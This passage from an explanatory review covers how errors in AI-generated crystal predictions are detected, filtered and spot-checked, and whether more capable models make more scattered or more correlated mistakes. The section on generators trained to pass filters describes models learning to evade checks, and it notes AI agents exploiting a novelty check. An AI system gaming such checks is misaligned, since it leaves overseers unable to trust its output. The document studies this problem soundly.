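Repetition made it much easier to know where to look. Schreurs's program was useful because the investigators already suspected that authors were reusing data. Juelsholt's paper starts from the earlier critics' findings about disorder, and a reader who knows those findings would naturally think to look for an older mixed crystal of tantalum and chromium.

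Repetition also helped to identify the cause. With LK-99, researchers could change the amount of copper sulfide and see the effect, but Cheetham and Seshadri had to infer the cause of GNoME's mistakes from what the doubtful entries had in common. That is weaker evidence than an experiment, although the mixed products that Di Gianluca and colleagues later obtained from other databases make the explanation more credible.

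The biggest difference is that the editors of *Acta Crystallographica* and the Bell Labs committee used the pattern to choose what to check, then checked each case before reaching a verdict. This was possible because they had only dozens of cases. Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of predictions this way, so any verdict on most of GNoME's list has to rest on inference.

Repetition was close to necessary for working out which of GNoME's unread predictions to distrust. If the mistakes had been scattered, experts could still have used a random sample to estimate what share of the list was wrong.

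## What happens when a known mistake becomes an automatic filter?

Once experts can describe a recurring mistake, a programmer can turn the description into a test and run it on every prediction in a list. GNoME's critics read predictions by hand and could not check them all. MatterGen's matcher was an early test of this kind, but it missed TaCr₂O₆. Researchers have since built broader tests for mixing, and chemists who study porous materials have automated a check on charges. These filters catch many of the mistakes experts had learned to recognise, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly of other kinds.

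### Tracing a prediction to its disordered parent

In *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the predicted crystal, treat some of its elements as indistinguishable, and check whether a more symmetrical crystal appears. Another approach would be to look for the prediction in a list of every ordered version of every known mixed crystal, but that list would be far too long because a mixed crystal can be ordered in so many ways.

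They compare crystals by a short text label that Huang, Nong and colleagues (2026) designed in *SWORD* for both ordered and mixed crystals. The label gives the space group, the sets of equivalent sites that the atoms occupy, and the element on each set. Two sites are equivalent if a symmetry of the crystal maps one onto the other. Where elements share a site, the label names them together without their proportions.

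For the layered version of NaKCl₂, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The program writes a label for the crystal as predicted, with sodium and potassium on separate sites.
2. It picks a group of two or more elements, such as sodium and potassium, and replaces them all with a dummy element X.
3. It works out the symmetry again. The two metals now look the same, so the layers disappear and the cubic symmetry of table salt returns.
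4. It writes a label for this crystal, with "sodium and potassium, mixed" in place of X. This describes a possible parent.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other group of elements. A crystal with n elements has 2ⁿ − n − 1 such groups, which is four for NaKCl₂ and 57 for an alloy of six elements.
6. It compares all these labels with the labels of crystals in the ICSD. If one matches a reported mixed crystal, that crystal counts as a disordered parent.

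Some of the groups make no chemical sense, such as sodium with chlorine, but they do little harm because hardly any reported crystal mixes such elements.

The family-tree labels ignore proportions, so they do not have the gap that probably let TaCr₂O₆ past MatterGen's matcher. But they also give a crystal with a trace of potassium on its sodium sites the same label as one with an even mixture. Huang and colleagues offer a separate number that distinguishes such crystals, the degree of mixing, which runs from near 0 for a trace to 1 for an even mixture, but the family comparison does not use it.

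The method also depends on how strictly the program tests for symmetry. Sorted atoms usually shift a little from their ideal positions, so the program must tolerate small differences. When Huang and colleagues distorted crystals at random, the labels stopped matching once the distortion passed a clear cutoff, which depended on this tolerance.

Yamazaki and colleagues tested the method on 35 of the A-Lab's products. Either the program or the critics had found a known mixed crystal for 22 of them. In 16 cases, the program found a parent that Leeman and colleagues had also named. For three others, K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, KPr₉(Si₃O₁₃)₂ and Mn₂VPO₇, the critics had suspected mixing but named no parent, and the program found one. The remaining three involve positional disorder, in which atoms are spread over several nearby positions. The method does not cover this kind of disorder, but the program found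 mixed parents for two of the three, though not the ones the critics had named. It found none for KMn₃O₆.

The program assigned parents to 21 of the 35 products, or 60%. But a prediction with a known parent is not necessarily wrong. For example, one of the 21 is KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂, whose sodium and potassium are probably ordered.

### Why GNoME scores only 0.73%

Yamazaki and colleagues then ran the program on much larger sets of ordered structures.

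| Set of ordered structures | Number checked | Share with a known disordered parent |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab products | 35 | 60% |
| MP-20 (Materials Project crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell) | 36,183 | 23.27% |
| Ordered crystals in the ICSD | 58,116 | 6.13% |
| Alex-MP-20 (adds crystals from Alexandria) | 50,000 | 3.75% |
| GNoME's stable structures | 50,000 | 0.73% |

The figure for GNoME's predictions is about eight times lower than the figure for crystals that chemists have measured and found to be ordered, because the program can match a prediction only to a reported parent made of the same elements. To match TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, it would need a reported crystal containing terbium, holmium, thulium and cobalt. Cheetham and Seshadri could link the compound to Ho₃Co, but the program can't because its labels name each rare earth separately. GNoME explored combinations of elements that chemists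 have rarely tried, so few of its predictions have a parent on record. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the predictions are less likely to be sorted mixtures.

Yamazaki and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound on how prone the structures are to disorder. It is not strictly a lower bound on the number of mistakes, because some of the matched structures may really form in the predicted order. About one in 16 ordered crystals in the ICSD has a known disordered parent, and Yamazaki and colleagues think most of these compounds can exist in both forms. A filter that rejected every match would discard these compounds.

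More than one in five of the MP-20 structures that Yamazaki and colleagues checked has a known disordered parent. Many developers train generators on MP-20, so those generators may be learning to produce ordered versions of disordered crystals. The set is supposed to contain compounds from the ICSD, but it has about 45,000 structures, and the ICSD has only about 20,000 distinct ordered crystals in the same size range. Yamazaki and colleagues suspect that some of the extra structures entered during later processing.

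### Generators built on symmetry

Yamazaki and colleagues also scored 10,000 structures from each of ten generators trained on MP-20. The table's last column counts structures that share a parent with a known ordered crystal, whether or not anyone has made the parent. These structures rearrange the atoms of a known crystal but are not necessarily doubtful.

| Generator | How it builds a crystal | Known disordered parent | Known ordered relative |
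|---|---|---|---|
| MiAD | Atom by atom | 14.24% | 25.43% |
| ADiT | Atom by atom | 12.61% | 28.12% |
| MatterGen | Atom by atom | 6.88% | 10.11% |
| Chemeleon2-RL | Atom by atom | 6.65% | 6.04% |
| CrystalDiT | Atom by atom | 5.05% | 13.69% |
| DiffCSP | Atom by atom | 4.88% | 10.13% |
| FlowMM | Atom by atom | 4.23% | 7.79% |
| DiffCSP++ | From symmetry | 4.48% | 4.44% |
| SymmCD | From symmetry | 3.83% | 3.26% |
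| WyFormer | From symmetry | 3.40% | 4.00% |

An all-atom model gives every atom in the cell its own element and position. Equivalent sites don't have to hold the same element, so similar metals can end up on separate sites in a pattern with no symmetry. Such patterns have space group P1, which accounts for less than 1% of the ICSD but nearly half of the structures from some all-atom models. Among these models' structures with a known disordered parent, the P1 share ranges from nearly half to almost all.

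A symmetry-based model assigns one element to each set of equivalent sites, so atoms cannot become sorted one at a time. The model can produce a sorted mixture only by using a less symmetrical space group in which those sites are no longer equivalent.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores only partly support it. The symmetry-based models average 3.9%, half the all-atom average of 7.8%. But the two groups overlap: FlowMM, an all-atom model, scored better than DiffCSP++, a symmetry-based one. DiffCSP++ adds symmetry constraints to DiffCSP, yet its share is only slightly lower, at 4.48% compared with 4.88%.

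Training data made about as much difference. MatterGen's share fell from 6.88% to 3.67% when it was trained on Alex-MP-20, and WyFormer's fell from 3.40% to 0.96%. These drops may partly reflect fewer mistakes and partly reflect more unusual combinations of elements with no recorded parent, as with GNoME. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison between the two kinds of model.

A stability check would not have removed most of these structures. Yamazaki and colleagues ran DFT on P1 structures with known parents from MiAD and MatterGen, and 80–90% were within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull.

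### Predicting disorder from a formula

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues built a neural network filter that estimates how likely a compound is to have mixed sites. It uses only the compound's formula, so it needs no known parent. Di Gianluca and colleagues later used this model to screen some of their 34 targets.

The researchers trained and tested the network on 118,684 ICSD crystals measured at room temperature and normal pressure, 35% of which were mixed. The network takes in the elements of a formula one after another, each as a list of numbers that summarises its chemistry, scaled by its share of the formula. It can therefore respond to the whole combination as well as to similar pairs. On crystals held back for testing, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a rule based on the pair of elements most prone to mixing and 65% for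 calling every crystal ordered. Similar elements are necessary for mixing but do not guarantee it.

Jakob and colleagues then applied the network to 554,054 GNoME structures. At a probability threshold of 50%, it classified 84% of them as probably disordered. At a stricter threshold of 70%, where it wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered ICSD crystals, the share was 80%. For Materials Project compounds that are not in the ICSD, the shares at the same thresholds were 47% and 39%. From MatterGen, they tested only TaCr₂O₆, which the network correctly classified as disordered.

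The two filters' estimates for GNoME therefore differ by a factor of more than 100. The family-tree method counts documented parents, while the classifier extrapolates from chemical trends. Evidence from individual compounds favours the classifier's higher figure. The classifier flagged nine of the ten random entries that Cheetham and Seshadri had traced to known crystals, and 16 of 23 A-Lab products with known mixed forms. Among Di Gianluca and colleagues' targets, 14 had a disorder probability above one half, and ten of those formed mixed crystals, though three of the ten are uncertain. If the same ratio held for GNoME, more than half of its list would form mixed crystals, but that is a long extrapolation from 14 alloys.

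Jakob and colleagues warn that the prediction is uncertain because GNoME's formulas differ considerably from those in their training data. The 90% may also be somewhat too high, because the data contain about three crystals for every two formulas, and a random split could put the same formula in both the training and test sets.

A single probability also doesn't show how ordered a material is. Peng and Zhong describe disorder as a continuum, measured by an order parameter that is 0 for a random arrangement and largest for a perfect one. YAl₃Cu₂, which passed the classifier and counts as one of Di Gianluca and colleagues' successes, reached only 0.7 on a scale where 1 is the predicted order.

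### Generating mixed crystals directly

A generator that can describe mixed sites doesn't need to sort the atoms onto separate sites. In *Dis-GEN*, Petersen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 138,692 ICSD crystals, 72,855 of which had mixed or partly empty sites. Dis-GEN is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each crystal into a list of numbers and another rebuilds the crystal from the list. Given new lists, the second network produces new crystals. Dis-GEN records what fraction of each set of sites each element occupies, so it can represent Na₀.₅K₀.₅Cl directly. When it rebuilt crystals held back from training, it got the space group right 99.4% of the time, and its fractions on mixed sites were off by 0.06 on average.

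Once the filter is automatic, checking the output becomes the hard part. Petersen and colleagues had to sample 400 random arrangements for each mixed candidate they studied in the zinc-vanadium-oxygen system, and none of the candidates was stable. The usual measures of novelty also don't apply to mixtures.

Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the output is also chemically unreasonable. One example is Na₇.₉₂Mg₈H₃.₇₆F₁₀.₈₈. Its sodium and magnesium normally give up about 24 electrons, while its fluorine and hydrogen can take fewer than 15. This is the reverse of the fault in GNoME's TbSmF₃₀, and it shows that allowing for mixing does not enforce other chemical rules.

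*DMFlow* (2026) presents a second generator of disordered crystals and the first benchmark for comparing such systems. The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* found only a limited number of systems that include defects or disorder in the generation step.

### Checking the charges

Rules about charge can also serve as filters, but they are hard to apply strictly. Petersen and colleagues automatically tested whether the charges in a crystal balance. About 55% of Dis-GEN's structures passed, but the pass rate was also only 55% for the real ICSD crystals in the test set. The program assumes that each element has its most common charge, which is often untrue in mixed crystals.

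Chemists have had more success with metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Researchers use computers to screen large databases of MOFs for uses such as storing gas or capturing carbon dioxide. In *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024), White and colleagues introduced MOSAEC, a program that checks the oxidation state of each metal, roughly the number of electrons it has given up. Each metal has only a few plausible values, so an impossible one suggests an error in the structure, such as a missing hydrogen atom.

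White and colleagues checked the program by hand against about 16,000 structures and found its error flags 95% accurate. They then ran it on 14 databases with more than 1.9 million MOFs. In most of the databases, over 40% of the structures had errors. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) reports that they also re-examined the best candidates from eight screening studies and found that 52% were chemically invalid. *MOFChecker*, a separate program that checks geometry and charges and repairs some faults, detected significant errors in 38% of an early MOF database.

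Chung and Lah trace many of these errors to a familiar difference between measured crystals, which often have partly filled sites, and simulations, which need one definite atom in each place. Automated software has to choose how to fill those sites, and a single misplaced proton can change the metal's apparent charge and the amount of gas the material seems to hold. Computer-generated MOFs have no partly filled sites, but they can still contain impossible charges or bonds.

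The maintainers of CoRE MOF, a major database of experimentally reported MOFs, now leave doubtful structures unrepaired. Their 2025 release marks 17,202 structures as ready for simulation and 23,635 as not ready. This sets aside more than half the collection, but aggressive automatic repair could introduce new errors.

A filter of this kind can flag an error without showing its cause. Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable classification of crystal structure error types using graph attention networks*, make the same point about existing checks, and they trained neural networks to sort errors by type. The cause matters to anyone who wants to correct the source of the errors. Automatic deletion also makes it harder to compare doubtful entries, as GNoME's critics did.

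### What a filter leaves behind

Di Gianluca and colleagues' results show the effect of filtering, although the team did not set out to study it. Sorting their 34 targets by the disorder probability from Jakob and colleagues' model gives two very different groups.

| What formed | Probability above 0.5 | Probability of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| An ordered compound with the right formula | 0 | 8 |
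| A mixed crystal | 10 | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 2 | 9 |
| Something unidentified | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **20** |

A filter that discarded the first group would have lost no successes and lowered the failure rate from 26 out of 34 to 12 out of 20. It would also have removed nearly all the mixed crystals, leaving only one among the 12 remaining failures. Nine of the others had separated into other compounds. A chemist who examined only the filtered list would see little sign of the mistake that had made the original so unreliable.

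The remaining failures are harder to explain, because X-ray data alone do not show whether the cause was heat, a slow reaction, a missing competing compound or a wrong energy. The vibration test would have caught some of these failures, including LaNiSi₃ and GdFeGe₃, which had a low disorder probability and looked clearly stable. Three targets passed the disorder model, the vibration test and the stability check but still separated into other compounds.

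None of the eight targets that the researchers had screened with the disorder model formed a mixed crystal. Three separated into other compounds, and most of the rest had appeared in earlier papers. The model cannot detect either problem. Screening with it may even make the second more common, since it was trained on known compounds and is most reliable for similar ones.

Suppose 40 of 100 predictions are wrong, 30 because they are sorted mixtures and ten for unrelated reasons. A filter removes 27 of the sorted mixtures and, by mistake, three of the 60 sound predictions. Of the 70 predictions left, 13 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 40% to 19%. An expert who reads ten predictions at random would find about three sorted mixtures before filtering, but usually none afterwards. The expert can therefore no longer find most of the wrong predictions by looking for one common fault.

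Developers can preserve this information by publishing the rejected predictions along with the reason for each rejection. Experts can then study the recurring mistake and check whether the filter is discarding sound compounds.

### Generators trained to pass

A filter's error rates hold only for structures like those used to measure them. Suppose a generator proposes two sound crystals for every sorted mixture, and a filter passes 95% of the sound crystals and 10% of the sorted mixtures. Among the structures that pass, sound crystals outnumber sorted mixtures by 19 to 1. Suppose developers then reward the generator for passing the filter, and it learns to produce sorted mixtures that pass half the time. If it still proposes two sound crystals for every sorted mixture, the ratio falls to 3.8 to 1, so passing the filter is much weaker evidence that a crystal is sound.

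Training might instead have the intended effect and make sorted mixtures rarer. The outcome depends on whether the generator can more easily avoid the mistake or hide it, and each of these filters can be passed without fixing the mistake. Adding another similar rare earth to a formula can leave it with no matching parent on record, although it makes mixing more likely. Changing the proportions by more than 10% defeats MatterGen's matcher. Jakob and colleagues' classifier is least reliable for elements that are scarce in the ICSD, and the one random GNoME entry it failed to flag contained actinium. Including a metal with many possible charges, such as manganese, makes a charge rule easier to satisfy. A generator can drift in these directions without any intent to deceive, and AI agents have already exploited a novelty check.

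GNoME may be an example of this kind of selection without training. Its novelty check excluded formulas already in databases built largely from ordered ICSD crystals. Jakob and colleagues suggest that this biased the remaining formulas towards disordered compounds, which would help explain why their classifier flags 80–84% of GNoME but only 39–47% of the Materials Project. They also point out that GNoME contains more compounds with four or more elements, which are more prone to mixing anyway, so the size of the selection effect is unknown.

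Developers train some generators to score well on novelty. Chemeleon2-RL's developers used reinforcement learning to steer it towards diverse and novel crystals, but 6.65% of its structures have a known disordered parent, which is in the middle of the range for all-atom models. Without the same model's share before this training, it is impossible to tell whether the reward made the mistake more or less common.

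*Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (Martirossyan, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator, OMatG-FC, that raises the same concern. It keeps the cell shape and atomic positions of a known crystal and chooses only the elements and the overall size, which can produce sorted mixtures. OMatG-FC achieved the highest rate of stable, unique and novel structures below the convex hull on the benchmark LeMat-GenBench. Yamazaki and colleagues cite that benchmark as an example of judging novelty against ordered crystals, a comparison that would not reveal sorted mixtures. They did not include OMatG-FC in their own benchmark, so how many of its novel structures have disordered parents is still unknown.

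The evidence is much stronger for the first effect than for the second. Laboratory results show that screening out likely mixtures leaves other kinds of failure, at least among 34 alloys. The claim that training weakens a filter is an inference, because none of these groups trained a generator against a test for mixing and then made the compounds that passed.

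## Do more capable AI systems make more scattered mistakes?

Filtering out one common mistake leaves errors that have less in common, and better training might do the same. Experts who spot-checked a more capable generator would then find fewer mistakes but learn less from each one. Most relevant studies test language models, and they measure different kinds of scatter. As language models become more accurate, different models increasingly make the same mistakes, while each model probably answers more consistently when asked the same question again. Researchers know much less about whether one system's mistakes on different tasks share causes, which is what spot checks depend on.

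### Scatter across items, runs and models

Mistakes are scattered across items if the wrong entries in one system's output have unrelated causes. This is the kind of scatter that matters for spot checks, which use a few entries to judge the rest.

Mistakes are scattered across runs if a system repeating a task sometimes gets it right or makes a different mistake. They are scattered across models if different systems fail on different tasks or give different wrong answers to the same one.

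Mistakes can be scattered across runs, causes or systems, and evidence about one kind of scatter isn't enough to draw conclusions about the others. DFT gives the same energy every time for the same crystal and settings, so 100 wrong predictions could have 100 unrelated causes and still be identical in every run. A language model that guesses whenever a metal has several possible charges would give varying answers, but its mistakes would all have one cause. Two generators trained on the same faulty database could make the same 100 unrelated mistakes.

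*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures scatter across runs and models together. It collects five answers to each question from each model, compares every run of one model with every run of another, and counts the pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. A high count would not show whether wrong answers to different questions had a common cause.

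### Repeated runs of one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether highly capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers fall from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

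In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Within single questions, runs with longer reasoning than the median also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though they call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that searches for the minimum of a function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. They concluded that advanced systems attempting complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents.

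In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions in the Gemma 3 family. RobertM also objected that a model with almost no error could score as highly incoherent, because the measure is a ratio. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result on reasoning length might come from the questions rather than the models, because for many questions a long chain of reasoning can plausibly end in more of the answer options than a short one can.

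Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with the ratio. In the multiple-choice tests behind the results on size, each run produces a single letter. The average is a geometric mean, which sharply shrinks an option's weight for every run that did not choose it, so nearly all the weight goes to the most common answer. If pₘ is the share of runs that give the most common answer and p₉ is the share that give the correct one, then for each question

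error-incoherence ≈ (1 − pₘ) / (1 − p₉)

A model that answers correctly in eight of nine runs has pₘ = p₉, so it scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine runs and the correct answer once scores (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125. The score therefore tends to rise as models become more accurate, even if their answers vary less.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, but error-incoherence rose in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

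Both findings can be true. Suppose a small model gets 30 questions wrong every time and, in a typical run, also misses ten that it sometimes gets right. A large model gets two wrong every time and misses five that it sometimes gets right. The large model is more consistent because it makes half as many occasional mistakes, but these make up 71% of its mistakes, compared with 25% of the small model's. Larger models are therefore probably more consistent overall, while a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that another attempt would avoid.

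This evidence doesn't apply well to models that generate crystals. Bias and variance are measured against a single correct answer, but a request for a stiff oxide has many correct answers, so a model that proposes a different crystal each time may not be making a mistake.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

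| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. The measure is

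κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options. By chance they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. A score of zero would mean that they were no more alike than unrelated models.

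The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because the best models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

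Later studies found that models share errors in other kinds of tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller model with publicly available weights. A group of n judges with an average correlation r gives about as much evidence as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent judges, so six frontier judges with a correlation of 0.44 gave about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. This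 fits the finding that similarly capable models share errors, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a frontier group failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations implied. Restricting the group to one model per provider did not close the gap. The size of the gap is hard to estimate from only 16 questions.

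*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of that correlation must come from surprising outcomes, which make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the lower correlation among people suggests that surprise doesn't explain all of it.

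If generators behave like these models, a fault that experts find in one system would be worth looking for in the next. For example, critics of GNoME and the A-Lab had already described the mistake that MatterGen made with TaCr₂O₆. But shared mistakes would not make a spot check easier if they were numerous and unrelated to one another.

### Patterns across questions

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) comes closer to measuring how scattered errors are across questions. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions need the same piece of knowledge.

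Within one model, independently drawn answers showed no such groups. This was almost inevitable, because a model that lacks a fact may get every question that depends on it wrong in every run, and answers that never change between runs cannot be correlated. Independent errors on other questions should coincide only by chance. Groups appeared only when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

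The comparison across 24 models is more informative. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the part that came from guessing, only a marginal excess remained. Ali linked it to Llama-3.2-1B and to two pairs of nearly identical models.

Scattered gaps in knowledge would produce this result. However, with 24 models, the test has only 24 observations for each pair of questions, so it could easily miss a modest shared cause. It also doesn't show whether mistakes become more scattered as models become more capable.

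### Softening in interatomic potentials

Materials science has a clearer example of a shared error that researchers found and reduced. Universal machine-learning interatomic potentials, such as the network that screened MatterGen's candidates, estimate a crystal's energy and the force on each atom much faster than DFT.

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that three early potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, underestimated energies and forces in many different tests. Their training data came mostly from crystals close to their lowest-energy arrangement and included few examples of atoms far from it.

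Near its resting position, an atom behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. Moving it a distance x raises the energy by ½kx² and produces a restoring force of −kx, where k is the stiffness. If a network learns a stiffness that is 20% too low, every energy rise and force will be 20% too small, so one calculation for a displaced atom can reveal the error. In the 2024 tests, further training on a single additional data point effectively corrected the softening. The paper concludes that a considerable fraction of these potentials' errors were highly systematic.

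Newer potentials have much less of this error. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) reports that training on structures far from equilibrium largely corrected it, and *MP-ALOE* (2025) describes a similar improvement. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), a larger, more capable model also made less of this shared mistake. The extra-large version of a potential called NequIP predicted forces that were 98% of the DFT values on distorted structures, compared with 86% for the small version.

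The bias can still spread when researchers use a softened potential to generate structures for its own further training. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this in simulated liquids by comparing the usual method with one that retrains the potential after each round of new data.

The remaining errors still follow some pattern. In *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) squeezed and stretched more than 3,000 crystals by up to 10% and compared eleven potentials with DFT. All eleven had larger median force errors when the crystals were squeezed than when they were stretched. When the crystals were squeezed or stretched by 10% in every direction, the errors under squeezing were 2.1 times as large as under stretching for crystals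 from a Materials Project dataset, and 3.3 times as large for a set based on experimental structures.

Much of this difference arises because squeezing produces larger forces. When Du and colleagues compared squeezed and stretched versions with similar forces, the ratios fell to between 0.99 and 1.20 for the first set and between 1.11 and 1.47 for the second. So all eleven potentials still shared a weakness on the experimental crystals, but it was much smaller than it appeared from the raw errors.

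*FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) looked at errors on individual atoms rather than averages. On one dataset, the newer potential UMA predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, compared with 4.6% for the early M3GNet. But UMA also had the largest share of errors above 5 eV/Å among eleven potentials, at 0.65% of atoms. Errors this large did not appear on structures like those in UMA's training data.

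In the study, about 27% of atoms were under a strong force, above 1 eV/Å. They accounted for 70% of M3GNet's errors larger than 0.5 eV/Å but only 57% of UMA's. These shares imply that an atom under strong force was about 6.3 times as likely as one under weaker force to have a large error in M3GNet, but only 3.6 times as likely in UMA. By this measure, large errors are harder to locate in UMA, the newer potential, though this compares only two models on one feature.

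In a test especially relevant to sorted mixtures, Amirian and colleagues took 305 groups of 20 structures. The structures in each group had the same composition and basic crystal type, but their atoms or vacancies were arranged differently. After adjusting the structures with each potential, they ranked every pair by energy. The potentials disagreed with DFT on 37–48% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With the atoms in the positions that DFT had found, they disagreed on 19–41%.

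The test was difficult for all eleven potentials because it used only the 20 lowest-energy arrangements in each group. Misranked pairs differed by 11 to 14 meV per atom on average, which is small but comparable to the margins that decide whether a compound lies on the convex hull. The error rates alone do not show whether the potentials misranked the same pairs.

### Five hundred materials and one plausible recipe

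Language models can now propose materials by running calculations over long sessions. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Such materials could help cool stacked computer chips. Each proposed material had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness, and pass a vibration test. The models found more than 500 materials that met these requirements in calculations.

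The models also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of each material. Thin-film experts wrote the grading rules, and a language model applied them. The start-up says the experts reviewed and calibrated the language model's grading. The grader judged only one of the recipes plausible. The start-up published the full verdicts for four of the seven models.

| Model | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Could be tried, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
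|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 163 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 224 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The most common failure, found in most of the critically flawed recipes, was that the steps offered no reasonable way to form the intended crystal. The start-up says the human experts' grading followed a similar pattern. An expert who read ten recipes from any of these models would soon have noticed this failure.

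Being better at finding materials did not guarantee being better at writing recipes. Opus 5 found 3.4 materials per run and Fable 5 found 1.7, but a larger share of Opus 5's recipes had critical flaws.

The most common failure can have several causes. A recipe may fail to produce the right crystal because the ingredients react with each other first, because the temperature favours a different compound, or because the material cannot form as a film at all. An expert who knows that most recipes fail in this way has reason to distrust the others, but does not know from this what is wrong with each one. The numbers also come from an automated grader and a company with an interest in the field. A strict grader could reject recipes that would work, and only laboratory work can show whether it did. The start-up was still trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

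### Why mistakes might become more scattered

Developers have good reason to start by fixing faults that each cause thousands of bad predictions, because these are easy to notice and worth correcting. They may never notice a fault that causes only one. Over time, the mistakes that remain should be rare and unrelated.

One way to express this is the probability that two wrong predictions, chosen at random, share a cause. If nᵢ predictions are wrong because of cause i, and N are wrong in total, the probability is

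P = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

With 40 wrong predictions, 30 are sorted mixtures and ten are wrong for unrelated reasons. The probability P that two of the wrong predictions, picked at random, share the same mistake is 56%. After a filter removes 27 of the sorted mixtures, P falls to 4%.

The history of softening supports the first half of this argument, since researchers identified a large shared error and greatly reduced it. UMA's less concentrated errors weakly support the second half. The arc-melting results of Di Gianluca and colleagues, in which screening out likely mixtures left other kinds of failure, also support it. But these results come from one pair of potentials and 34 alloys. A direct test would trace the causes of mistakes in large random samples from an older and a newer generator, which nobody has done.

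### Why shared causes might persist

The opposite argument is that mistakes become less scattered as systems become more capable, because the systems learn from DFT. Even a perfect copy of DFT would keep DFT's mistakes, so as a network's own errors shrink, the errors it inherits make up a larger share of those that remain.

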